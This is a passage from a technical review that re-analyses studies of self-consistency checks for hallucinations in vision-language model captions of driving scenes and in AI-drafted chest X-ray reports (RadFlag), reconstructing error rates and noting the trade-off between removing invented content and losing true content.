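|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
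| LLaVA | GPT-4o | Original | 87.6% | 80.1% | 29.9% | 0.084 |
| LLaVA | GPT-4o | Filtered | 92.9% | 78.2% | 13.9% | −0.048 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Original | 96.5% | 94.0% | 8.5% | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Filtered | 96.9% | 93.8% | 2.1% | −0.029 |
| LLaVA | Llama3 | Filtered | 86.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% | −0.045 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3 | Filtered | 96.4% | 99.7% | 0.0% | −0.011 |

Llama3 flagged none of the filtered captions that contained an invented road user. On the original captions, its catch rate was 1.9% for LLaVA's captions of PREPER CITY images and 0% for the other three combinations of captioner and dataset. Its precision and retention were high because it passed almost every caption and most captions were already correct.

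GPT-4o was a stricter checker. On LLaVA's original captions, it flagged 30% of those with an invented road user and 20% of those without one. The resulting MCC was 0.084, barely above zero. When GPT-4o checked its own captions, it flagged fewer than 10% of those with an invented road user.

The results for overlooked road users look more encouraging:

| Captioner | Checker | Captions | Precision | Retention | Catch rate | MCC |
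|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | GPT-4o | Original | 72.7% | 78.1% | 19.6% | −0.025 |
| LLaVA | GPT-4o | Filtered | 72.7% | 87.8% | 38.3% | 0.303 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Original | 72.7% | 93.8% | 5.9% | −0.005 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Filtered | 72.7% | 97.7% | 14.9% | 0.242 |
| LLaVA | Llama3 | Original | 72.8% | 98.4% | 0.5% | −0.043 |
| LLaVA | Llama3 | Filtered | 72.8% | 99.5% | 3.2% | 0.107 |
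| GPT-4o | Llama3 | Original | 73.6% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3 | Filtered | 73.6% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.092 |

The MCC rises in all four pairs of rows, from about zero to as much as 0.30. Filtering changes the captions, so the two rows of each pair cover different texts, and the rise alone doesn't show that the check got better at spotting incomplete captions. To interpret the rise, we need to know how many captions were correct before and after filtering.

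### Reconstructing the trade-off

The tables in the study do not list these shares, but its published rates determine them. The calculation below is our own.

Let $\pi$ be the share of captions that are correct, $P$ the precision, $R$ the retention and $S$ the catch rate. The captions that are correct and pass the check make up a share $\pi R$ of the total. Those that are incorrect and pass make up $(1-\pi)(1-S)$. Precision is then

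$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)(1-S)}.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{P(1-S)}{P(1-S) + (1-P)R}.$$

For invented road users in LLaVA's original captions, with GPT-4o as the checker, this is

$$\pi = \frac{0.8763 \times 0.7014}{0.8763 \times 0.7014 + 0.1237 \times 0.8010} = 0.861.$$

So 86.1% of the captions invented no road user, and 13.9% invented at least one. The same formula gives the other shares:

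| Captions (checked by GPT-4o) | Invent a road user: original | Filtered | Overlook a road user: original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 13.9% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 3.0% | 27.2% | 30.1% |

Filtering more than halved the share of LLaVA captions with an invented road user, but increased the share that omitted a real one by about eight percentage points. Filtering can only delete mentions, so the change in each share equals the share of captions that gained or lost that type of error. Out of every 1,000 LLaVA captions, about 74 lost their last invented road user, and about 81 that had been complete lost a real one. For GPT-4o, about 7 captions per 1,000 lost their last invented road user and 29 became incomplete.

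These figures probably understate what the filter deleted. A caption that already omitted a cyclist counts as incomplete both before and after the filter removes its pedestrians. Likewise, a caption with two invented details does not count as improved if the filter removes only one.

Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If inventing a road user and overlooking one were equally harmful, filtering LLaVA's captions would do slightly more harm than good. Filtering GPT-4o's captions is worthwhile only if an invention is about four times as harmful as an omission. In driving, an omission is more likely to be the worse error, because a missed pedestrian can be fatal.

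With Llama3 as the checker, filtering deleted so little that each of these shares changed by less than one percentage point.

The baselines in the study's text differ from those implied by its tables. According to the text, 76.39% of LLaVA's captions and 94.51% of GPT-4o's contain no invented road users before any check, but the rates in the tables imply 86.1% and 96.4%. For overlooked road users, the text gives 76.95% and 75.1% of captions as complete, while the tables imply 73.2% and 72.8%. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same captions. If only 76.39% of LLaVA's original captions had been free of invented road users, the published retention and catch rate would give a precision of about 79% instead of 87.6%.

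The reason for the mismatch is unclear, but the tables are at least consistent with each other. The share of captions that pass the check, $\pi R / P$, is 78.7% for LLaVA's captions checked by GPT-4o and 93.9% for GPT-4o's captions, under both definitions and both before and after filtering. The direction of the trade-off therefore seems more reliable than the exact starting levels.

### How deletion changed the scores

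The constant pass rates also explain the MCC values. They suggest that the whole-caption check flagged the same captions in both comparisons, and that only the contents of the captions changed. We can use the reconstructed shares to compare the LLaVA captions that passed with those that GPT-4o flagged:

| LLaVA captions | Passed (79% of all) | Flagged (21% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a road user, original | 12% | 19% |
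| Invent a road user, filtered | 7% | 4% |
| Overlook a road user, original | 27% | 25% |
| Overlook a road user, filtered | 27% | 63% |

Before filtering, the flag was almost unrelated to whether a caption overlooked a road user, and flagged captions were slightly more complete than the others. Filtering then deleted sentences from captions that disagreed with their comparison samples, and the share of flagged captions that overlooked someone rose from 25% to 63%. The MCC rose from −0.02 to 0.30 because the filter had made many already flagged captions incomplete, not because the flag had become better at finding incomplete captions.

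The opposite happened with invented road users. Before filtering, the flag was slightly informative, since 19% of the flagged captions contained an invention, compared with 12% of those that passed. Filtering removed most of the inventions from the flagged captions, which left them less likely to contain one than the captions that passed. The flag then caught only 13.9% of the remaining inventions, whereas flagging 21% of the captions at random would catch about 21%, so its MCC is negative. A system that withheld the flagged captions after filtering would discard the ones least likely to contain an invented road user, although most of them would be incomplete.

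In the captions that passed, filtering reduced inventions from 12% to 7% without making any more of them incomplete. The precision for overlooked road users is identical before and after filtering in all eight combinations of dataset, captioner and checker, which is hard to explain. Perhaps the filter removed only inventions from these captions, but the exact agreement may also come from how the team computed the scores.

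### Two countries, day and night

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues found no significant difference between the two datasets. Repeating the calculation for each dataset supports them, at least for the direction of the changes. All shares are again for captions that GPT-4o checked:

| Captioner | Dataset | Invent a road user: original → filtered | Overlook a road user: original → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
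| LLaVA | Waymo | 15.5% → 6.8% | 29.7% → 36.6% |
| LLaVA | PREPER CITY | 12.4% → 6.3% | 24.2% → 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | Waymo | 3.2% → 2.6% | 30.7% → 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | PREPER CITY | 4.1% → 3.4% | 23.7% → 27.4% |

Inventions became rarer and omissions more common in every row, so the trade-off is not specific to American streets or to one set of labels.

They also divided the Waymo images by time of day and concluded that the method performed better on daytime images, but their results for invented road users are more mixed. The table shows results for LLaVA's original captions with GPT-4o as the checker. We calculated the first two rows, and the others are published results.

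| | Day | Dawn and dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions that invent a road user | 19% | 12% | 11% |
| Captions that pass the check | 85% | 80% | 76% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Retention | 88.3% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Catch rate | 26.1% | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| MCC | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.120 |

Retention was highest by day, so the check wrongly flagged fewer correct captions. But precision and the catch rate were lowest by day, and the MCC was highest at dawn and dusk. After filtering, the catch rate fell to 8.1% by day, 23.5% at dawn and dusk, and 0% at night.

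LLaVA's captions agreed with each other less often at night than by day, although fewer of the night captions contained an invented road user. The contrast is sharper for GPT-4o, since the published rates imply that none of its original night captions contained an invented road user, yet the check flagged 12% of them. Poor light seems to make descriptions vary more, and the check treats this variation as a sign of error even when the statements are true. Comparisons between times of day need some caution, however, because the images also show different scenes. A model may name more things by day, which gives it more chances to contradict the labels.

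### How the authors read the results

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that SelfCheckGPT and their adaptation can filter hallucinations from traffic captions. They add that the filtering misses some hallucinations, and the thesis repeats this assessment. They call the overall improvement marginal and acknowledge that GPT-4o, as the checker, mislabelled a lot of correct content.

This is a fair description of the check's effect on invented road users. LLaVA's filtered captions contained far fewer of them, which could justify the method for applications where false statements are the main concern. However, the study does not mention that filtering made more captions incomplete. It presents the scores for overlooked road users as a measure of how well the check works, but making captions incomplete raises the MCC in those scores.

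Their favourable view of Llama3 is also hard to support. They consider it better than GPT-4o at recognising correct content because its precision and retention were higher. But on LLaVA's filtered captions, a program that passed everything would beat Llama3 on both, with 100% retention and 86.4% precision.

The authors list several weaknesses in the data. They used Waymo's labels unchanged, although spot checks had found some errors. Captions may also have lost credit for naming a road user with an unexpected synonym. These problems affect the original and filtered captions alike, so they could shift the starting levels more than the changes after filtering.

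Vehicles dominated the images, and the authors warn that the sample may include too few pedestrians and cyclists to represent these groups well. The published rates do not distinguish between a caption that lost its mention of cars and one that lost its mention of the only cyclist. The authors call for more research on vulnerable and overlooked road users, and the group returned to the problem in *BetterCheck*.

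## Overlooked road users: the tests of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study scored its captions against dataset labels, which cover little besides road users. For *BetterCheck*, published in July 2025, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had people judge every sentence against the image. They also compared the captions with Waymo's labels to find which road users the models had overlooked.

The team took 500 front-camera images from 20 Waymo driving scenes, choosing 25 clearly different images from each. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V described each image three times. The prompt again asked for one object per sentence and told the models to mention all types of object, "especially people". Each model then checked its own captions. Each caption served in turn as the main response, and the model compared every sentence in it with the other two captions of the same image.

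### What self-checking gained and lost

| | GPT-4o | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences before the check | 99.6% | 85.6% |
| True sentences after the check | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Share of true sentences lost | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Catch rate | 41% | 25% |
| MCC | 0.075 | 0.138 |

GPT-4o made so few errors that the self-consistency check had almost nothing to remove. LLaVA made more, but its check flagged about three true sentences for every false one.

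LLaVA's gain of 3.4 points is probably too high. The published precision, retention and catch rate are consistent only if 87.2% of the checked sentences were true to begin with, which would make the gain 1.8 points. GPT-4o's catch rate of 40.91% is also uncertain because it may be based on only a few dozen false sentences, such as 9 caught out of 22 or 18 out of 44. Its error rate of 0.4% is hard to measure because the annotators disagreed fairly often. On captions that more than one of them labelled, agreement ranged from 50% to 80%, partly because some annotators labelled a vehicle as a pick-up truck and others labelled it as a car.

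By MCC, LLaVA looks like the better checker, although GPT-4o lost fewer true sentences and caught more false ones. The reason becomes clear if we write the MCC in another form, which holds whenever a filter does better than chance:

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(\text{retention} + \text{catch rate} - 1)\,(\text{precision} + \text{share of deletions that are right} - 1)}$$

The first bracket, which measures how well the check separates true from false sentences, is 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for LLaVA. The second bracket depends heavily on how common errors are. Only 2% of the sentences deleted from GPT-4o's output were false, compared with 25% for LLaVA, so the second bracket is 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for LLaVA. Even if the check had caught every false sentence from GPT-4o while deleting the same 8.6% of true ones, the MCC would have been only 0.21. When errors are this rare, a filter must retain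 very close to 100% of true sentences to get a high MCC.

The published self-check results for MiniCPM-V are unusable, so we don't know how well it checks itself. They are identical to the results of comparing its captions with Waymo's labels, including the MCC of 0.3702, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers. They also contradict the judgements of the human annotators, who found 94.8% of MiniCPM-V's sentences correct. The published precision and catch rate of 100%, retention of 25.56% and accuracy of 60% would require about 54% of the sentences to be correct.

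Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that the models can improve their captions by removing inconsistent sentences. For GPT-4o and LLaVA, doing so raises precision slightly but also removes roughly a tenth of the captions' true sentences.

### Road users the captions never mentioned

Before any filtering, GPT-4o's captions covered 78% of the labelled road users, LLaVA's 56% and MiniCPM-V's 26%. GPT-4o's sentences were almost perfect, but they left out more than a fifth of the road users, the most important things to describe.

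The 26% figure for MiniCPM-V conflicts with the authors' impression that it "does not seem to miss anything". The rule that excluded sentences of more than 50 characters may explain the conflict. A cyclist whom MiniCPM-V mentioned only in a long sentence might then count as overlooked. If so, the figure reflects the scoring more than what the model could recognise.

In the same comparison, no model named a road user who was missing from the labels. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Waymo's manual labels, but good labels don't prevent a model from inventing a pedestrian. The published rates in the 2024 study imply that 15.5% of LLaVA's captions of Waymo images included an invented road user. A rate of zero is hard to accept without knowing how the team matched sentences to labels.

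They did not publish the coverage after filtering. If the check deletes true mentions of road users as often as other true sentences, GPT-4o's coverage would fall from 78% to about 71%, and LLaVA's from 56% to about 50%. Coverage of cars probably falls less, because nearly every caption of a busy street mentions them, and coverage of distant cyclists probably falls more.

### When the check judges a whole list

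In September 2026, the Gothenburg group published a test on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues chose 1,000 daytime images from Boston and labelled them by hand because earlier research had found mistakes in the original annotations. They asked for a list of objects rather than sentences, using a fixed vocabulary of cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights with their colour. Each object had to be listed separately, so three cars had to appear as "car, car, car".

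Counting objects makes this test harder than the earlier ones, in which "There are pedestrians" covered everyone in view. But it is more lenient in one respect, because the rules excluded pedestrians on the pavement. A model that missed someone waiting to step into the road therefore made no error.

The team compared each list with the labels. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of invented and overlooked objects by the number of objects in the list and labels combined, counting matches once. Suppose the image shows three cars and a pedestrian, and the model lists two cars and a bus. It has overlooked one car and the pedestrian and invented the bus. The list and labels combined contain five objects, so the error rate is three out of five, or 60%.

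| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that match the labels exactly | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Overlooked objects per invented one | 2.0 | 13.8 | 6.3 |

All three models missed more road users than they invented, and the gap was largest for GPT-4o. The totals count a missed pedestrian the same as a missed fourth car in a queue, so they don't show how many of the omissions were dangerous.

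The team then ran the self-consistency check on the same images. LLaVA produced five lists per image, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four supported the first. A list passed if its support score was above 0.5.

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 57 | 633 |
| Wrong list | 5 | 305 |

The catch rate was 98.4%, but retention was only 8.3%. A system that withheld every flagged list would have an answer rate of 6.2%, or 62 outputs for 1,000 images. A second run gave almost the same result, with 57 correct and 5 wrong lists passing again. (The paper's written definition of a false positive would swap the 5 and the 305, but its precision and catch rate fit the table above.)

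The check was somewhat informative, since 92% of the lists that passed were correct, compared with 69% of all lists. Its balanced accuracy, the average of retention and catch rate, was 53.3%, compared with the 50% expected from flagging lists at random. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues call this balanced accuracy moderately positive.

Two design choices could explain why so little passed. First, the 2024 pipeline scored each sentence separately, whereas here a single unsupported object or a different number of cars could make the whole list fail. If a list has five entries and each independently has a 0.8 probability of recurring in another list, all five recur together only 33% of the time. Second, the threshold of a score above 0.5 required support from at least three of the four comparison samples, whereas two were enough in 2024.

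| Chance of passing | 2 of 4 required | 3 of 4 required |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 97% | 82% |
| List of five entries | 40% | 11% |

The last figure is close to the observed retention of 8.3%, although the recurrence probability is invented. In this example, changing the unit reduces retention far more than changing the threshold does.

It is also unclear what "correct" means in the self-check results. The team counted 690 of LLaVA's lists as correct, but only 78 (7.8%) matched the labels exactly. Perhaps a list counted as correct if it contained no invented objects, even if it was incomplete. In that case, the other 310 lists would have to contain all 1,418 invented objects, about 4.6 each, which is possible if LLaVA tends to repeat an entry many times. If both results describe the same lists, at least 555 of the 633 "correct" lists that the check flagged contained some error. The check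 would then have flagged fewer good lists than the retention rate suggests, but many of the 57 "correct" lists that passed might be incomplete too.

### Voting, and looking at earlier frames

Agreement can also decide whether something is present at all. In the group's pedestrian experiment of 2024, the team used not only full images but also 1,868 smaller regions, made by splitting each image into four, and asked about each region three times. The counts let us compare the majority vote with other rules:

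| | GPT-4V: pedestrians found | GPT-4V: false alarms | LLaVA: pedestrians found | LLaVA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 96% | 18% | 37% | 34% |
| Majority of three | 96% | 15% | 31% | 29% |
| At least one yes | 98% | 30% | 72% | 70% |

The first figure for each model is the share of the 427 regions with a pedestrian in which the rule gives a yes, and the second is the share of the 1,441 empty regions in which it does. (The published counts for LLaVA are 369 regions short. The table assigns these to empty regions with one yes and two noes, which fits the study's other results.)

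Voting helped GPT-4V a little by reducing false alarms, but it made LLaVA miss more pedestrians because LLaVA usually answered no. Treating a single yes as a detection would have raised LLaVA's detection rate to 72%, but it would also have produced almost as many false alarms in empty regions. Changing the voting rule can't fix this because LLaVA's answers had little to do with whether a pedestrian was there.

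Earlier video frames provide evidence that repeated questions about one frame do not. In the human labels, only 5% of the regions without a pedestrian had contained one in both previous frames. But 28% of LLaVA's "no" answers and 16% of GPT-4V's came after the model had answered "yes" for the same region in both previous frames, which suggests that many of these "no" answers were omissions. The team therefore let detections in both previous frames overrule a "no".

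The rule raised LLaVA's detection rate from 38% to 50% on the American images and from 34% to 39% on the Swedish ones. However, random answers with the same rule reached 59% on both, so at least part of the improvement came from answering yes more often. GPT-4V's detection rates were lower with the rule (94% and 86%) than with single answers (99% and 92%). The rule can only add detections, so it cannot lower the rate on the same frames, and the two sets of results probably cover different ones.

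A stricter check used the video to reduce false alarms. Since pedestrians don't move far between frames, the team split each frame into 15 regions and accepted a detection only if GPT-4V had also detected a pedestrian in that region or a neighbouring one in the two previous frames. With this check, GPT-4V found 96% of the pedestrians with an accuracy of 86%, although many false alarms remained, especially in the Swedish images. The check can also reject the first detection of someone who has just stepped out from behind a parked car, because there are no earlier detections to confirm it.

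### Seconds per answer

In the nuScenes test, the models took six seconds on average to respond to a prompt. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues measured this on only ten prompts per model, but a better measurement would not make the check fast enough for a moving car. The check needs nine calls, five to produce lists and four to produce verdicts. At six seconds per call, running the five list calls in parallel and then the four verdict calls in parallel would take 12 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 167 metres. The nine calls would take 54 seconds if they ran one after another.

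Hazards often pass more quickly than that. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 dashcam clips of rare or dangerous events for *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*. The events lasted 3.5 seconds on average.

*BetterCheck* reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Large models need too much computation to run inside the vehicle, and running them in a data centre adds network delay. The authors expect later models to reduce both problems.

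Some of the delay comes from using a language model as the checker. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace that model with a short calculation. They turn each caption into a vector, find the patterns most of the vectors share, and choose the caption that deviates least from them. With three small models captioning in parallel, this took 0.84 seconds per scene, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres.

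They tested it on 300 nuScenes images, shrunk to provoke more errors. Choosing among ten captions from one model raised the share of captions without hallucinations by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. With captions from all three models, the share reached 87%. The speed makes consistency methods look more practical, but this score counts only invented or wrong details, and a caption that leaves out a pedestrian can still be closest to the consensus.

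Long and colleagues also tried having the models revise their captions after reading each other's. This took 1.7 to 2.6 seconds, and 79% to 82% of the resulting captions were free of hallucinations. The researchers observed that models often left out details on which they might disagree, a loss that exclusion also causes.

### Testing before deployment and checking in use

The nuScenes results led Mahawatta Dona and colleagues to argue that manufacturers should qualify a model before deployment as well as check its output on the road. They are mainly concerned that a checker which is itself a language model can hallucinate too, as can any model added to check the checker. Comparing the outputs with human labels avoids this problem and gives the same score every time for the same outputs.

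Such a test also measures omissions, which a self-consistency check cannot, and can guide the choice of model. On the 1,000 images, GPT-4.5 overlooked 532 fewer objects than GPT-4o but invented 98 more. An engineer who considers a missed road user worse than a false alarm would choose GPT-4.5.

The paper also argues that a VLM used as a safety component in a car would probably fall under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Providers would then have to document risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system after its release. Existing vehicle safety standards, such as ISO 26262, give little concrete guidance on how to do this for language models. A repeatable test with published error rates could supply part of the evidence.

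However, labels exist only for images already collected. The qualification test used clear daytime scenes from one city, so a good score would not show how the model behaves in snow or at night. A self-check needs no labels and can run on any scene while the model is in use, so the authors want both kinds of test. They also report that the comparison with labels was more accurate than the self-check, but this follows from the design because the labels are the right answers.

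The strongest reason to test first may be that the same labelled images can test the checker as well as the captioner, though the study doesn't spell this out. Testing with them showed that the check would have withheld 94% of the outputs, which a manufacturer would want to know before installing it in a car.

### Do newer models still overlook things?

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the versions of LLaVA in these studies. Recent driving benchmarks show whether omissions are still common, but they test models without a self-consistency filter, so they provide no newer figures for the retention and catch rates above.

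Manalu and colleagues gave 25 models 16 frames from each of their dashcam clips. Another language model judged whether each answer identified the same event as the human-approved description, including its cause, the road users responsible and the timing. When the prompt asked for a detailed description, GPT-5 succeeded on 31% of the clips, Gemini 3 Flash on 30% and the largest Qwen3-VL on 17%. GPT-5 achieved the best result with any prompt, 46.5%, when asked to decide whether something unusual or dangerous was happening and explain why.

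In that last test, GPT-5 reported such an event in 98% of the clips. Every clip contains one, so always answering yes would score 100%, and the gap between 98% and 46.5% shows how often the model reported an event without correctly explaining it. The scoring is strict, since an answer that names the right car but the wrong cause fails. Even so, Manalu and colleagues found many fluent descriptions that ignored the hazard, along with invented vehicles and actions. Models with extra training on driving data had no consistent advantage, and existing methods against hallucination did not consistently help.

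Some small models still tend to favour one answer, the bias that made majority voting fail in 2024. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was no, but on only 44% of those whose answer was yes. Moondream had the opposite bias, with 47% right when the answer was no and 76% when it was yes. The strongest models were more balanced and reached an overall accuracy of 76% to 78%. Across the benchmark, models usually gave the same answer to a reworded question, but this consistency was weak evidence that they had used the image, because they were close to chance when the question contained a negation and still made confident driving decisions when the image was blank.

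A model could also handle omissions by abstaining when the images don't show enough to answer. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) test this in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They ask each question twice, once with all the necessary camera views, when the model should answer, and once with a crucial view or moment missing, when it should abstain. Without extra training, the best model answered 67% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. It met the full standard on only 22%, because that also required abstaining at the right time and locating all the relevant evidence in the images. Fine-tuning nearly tripled the score of Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) to 63%.

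Several descriptions are needed because a model's confidence in a single answer is not a reliable warning of error. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models small enough to be candidates for use in vehicles. They used an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. On questions from French driving-theory tests, its AUROC was between 49% and 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On questions about objects in nuScenes images, it ranged from 52% to 67%. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the nuScenes questions fell from 42% to 30%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 50 to 63 points.

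Models are also poor at predicting which scenes will mislead them. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) is a benchmark of road images from Bangladesh. Human annotators marked 65% of the images as likely to provoke hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 4.6, a successor to the model in *BetterCheck*, flagged none of these images as risky, and InternVL3-8B flagged 0.3%. These figures measure the models' warnings, not how often they hallucinated, but a car could not use such warnings to decide when to check a description again.

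## RadFlag: removing sentences from chest X-ray reports

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) adapts the self-consistency check to VLMs that draft chest X-ray reports. Chest X-rays in public datasets come with a radiologist's written report, which the researchers used to tune the filter and measure how well it works. They set the threshold for flagging a sentence from labelled data, whereas the Gothenburg group had used an arbitrary 50%.

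The researchers tested two report generators, MedVersa and RaDialog, which were then among the best on a public leaderboard. Errors were much more common than in the street captions. The radiologist's report did not fully support 37% of MedVersa's sentences and 48% of RaDialog's.

### One report against ten others

The generator writes the main response at temperature 0.1 and ten comparison samples at a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues read outputs to choose the higher temperature, 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog. These settings gave varied text that still read like radiology reports.

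GPT-4 then receives one sentence of the main response and all ten samples. It sorts the samples by whether they entail the sentence completely, partially or not at all. The support score, from 0 to 10, is the number of samples that entail the sentence completely or partially. Because one call covers all ten samples, a report of seven sentences takes 18 calls in total, compared with 81 for the prompting variant of SelfCheckGPT.

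In this invented example, the main response mentions a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and a fracture:

| Sentence | Complete | Partial | None | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| There is no pneumothorax. | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| There is a left rib fracture. | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

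With a threshold of 6, the filter flags only the fracture. The three samples that partially support the effusion describe it as moderate instead of small. If partial support did not count, the effusion would score 4 and the filter would flag it too.

Zhang and colleagues count partial support because the generators often get details wrong at high temperature that they get right at low temperature. In one case, the main response correctly put the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 units above the point where the windpipe divides, but a comparison sample put it at 3.5. The sample was wrong, so the disagreement was a poor reason to delete the sentence.

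The same leniency lets errors of degree through. In their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues counted a sentence as true only if the radiologist's report completely entailed it. A sentence reporting mild heart enlargement is therefore a hallucination if the radiologist wrote "moderate", but every sample that mentions an enlarged heart still counts as support for it.

### What silence means in a radiology report

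In the example, seven of the nine samples that support "There is no pneumothorax" don't mention a pneumothorax. GPT-4 is instructed to count them as support because radiologists usually list the abnormalities they see and omit many normal findings. But if a sentence reports an abnormality, such as a fracture, a sample that doesn't mention it counts against the sentence.

This rule handles a weakness of the basic check, in which any omission in a sample lowers a true statement's score. But it also makes it harder to remove a false statement that a finding is absent. If the patient has a pneumothorax and the main response says there is none, every sample that doesn't mention pneumothorax counts as support for that response. At least five of the ten samples must explicitly contradict the false statement before its score falls below 6.

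Even then, deleting the denial would not help much, because a reader who follows the same convention assumes the lung is normal when the report mentions no problem. The convention also makes wrong deletions more serious than in a street caption, because removing a true sentence reporting an effusion leaves a report that implies there is none.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal risk control

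A threshold of 6 means little in itself, since it depends on the generator and the temperature. Zhang and colleagues set it with conformal risk control, a statistical procedure that uses labelled examples to keep an expected error under a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it for any setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. Each of $n$ calibration cases has a loss that never increases with $\lambda$ and is at most $B$. If $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss and $\alpha$ the chosen limit, the procedure picks

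$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The symbol "inf" means the smallest value that meets the condition. The left side is the average loss over $n+1$ cases, assuming the unseen case has the worst possible loss. If the unseen case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, each of the $n+1$ cases was equally likely to be the unseen one, so the expected loss on the unseen case is at most $\alpha$.

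In RadFlag, a sentence has a loss of 1 if it is true and the filter flags it, and 0 otherwise, so $B = 1$. Zhang and colleagues' published formula for the threshold appears to contain two misprints. It multiplies the average loss by $(n+1)/n$ instead of $n/(n+1)$, the factor that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also gives. It also keeps the "inf" of the original formula, which selects the smallest permitted threshold. Because a higher threshold in RadFlag flags more sentences and so increases the loss, the smallest permitted threshold is always 0, at which the filter flags nothing. The formula should select the largest permitted threshold instead.

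In an invented example, the calibration set has $n = 99$ sentences, 60 true and 39 false, and the limit is 0.05. With the correct factor, the left side of the condition is the number of true sentences flagged plus one, divided by 100.

| Threshold | True sentences flagged | False sentences flagged | Left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 0.04 |
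| 6 | 4 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 6 | 14 | 0.07 |

The largest permitted threshold is 6. The published formula, read literally, would give 0. If "inf" were corrected but the factor left as printed, the left side at 6 would be 0.0508 and the procedure would choose 5. The factor hardly matters in a calibration set of about 2,000 sentences. Zhang and colleagues report thresholds of 6 for MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog, so they evidently did not use "inf" as printed.

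### What the limit covers

The loss limits true sentences flagged as a share of all sentences, although Zhang and colleagues informally describe it as a limit on the share of true sentences flagged. In the example, the filter wrongly flags 4 of 99 sentences, or 4.0%, which is within the limit. Only 60 of the 99 sentences are true, so the filter flags 6.7% of the true sentences.

With the limit set at 5% of all sentences, the filter wrongly flagged 3.8% of MedVersa's sentences and 4.5% of RaDialog's, or 6.0% and 8.6% of their true sentences. The guarantee also protects true content less when the generator makes more errors. If half the sentences are false, the same limit permits the loss of 10% of the true ones. Calibrating on true sentences alone would limit the share of true sentences lost, which matters for completeness.

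The guarantee is weaker in practice for two further reasons. Sentences from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 calibration reports provide less evidence than 2,000 unrelated sentences would. The limit also applies only to X-rays like those in the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues drew their images from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of chest X-rays with reports, and favoured cases whose reports seldom refer to earlier scans, although ordinary hospital reports often do.

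### What the filter flagged

The team used 300 image-report pairs for calibration and 208 for testing. They tried limits of 5% and 2%. The following rates come from their published counts:

| Generator | Limit | Threshold | Flags that are right | Catch rate | Retention | True sentences before → after deletion | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 5% | 6 | 73% | 28% | 94% | 63% → 69% | 0.31 |
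| MedVersa | 2% | 4 | 82% | 16% | 98% | 63% → 67% | 0.26 |
| RaDialog | 5% | 4 | 71% | 24% | 91% | 52% → 57% | 0.21 |
| RaDialog | 2% | 2 | 78% | 13% | 97% | 52% → 55% | 0.18 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the precision of the flags, which at 73% is far higher than the 2% for GPT-4o and 25% for LLaVA in *BetterCheck*. But most of this advantage comes from the higher error rate in the X-ray reports. For MedVersa, retention and catch rate add up to 22 percentage points more than random flagging would give, compared with 32 points for GPT-4o's street captions and 14 for LLaVA's.

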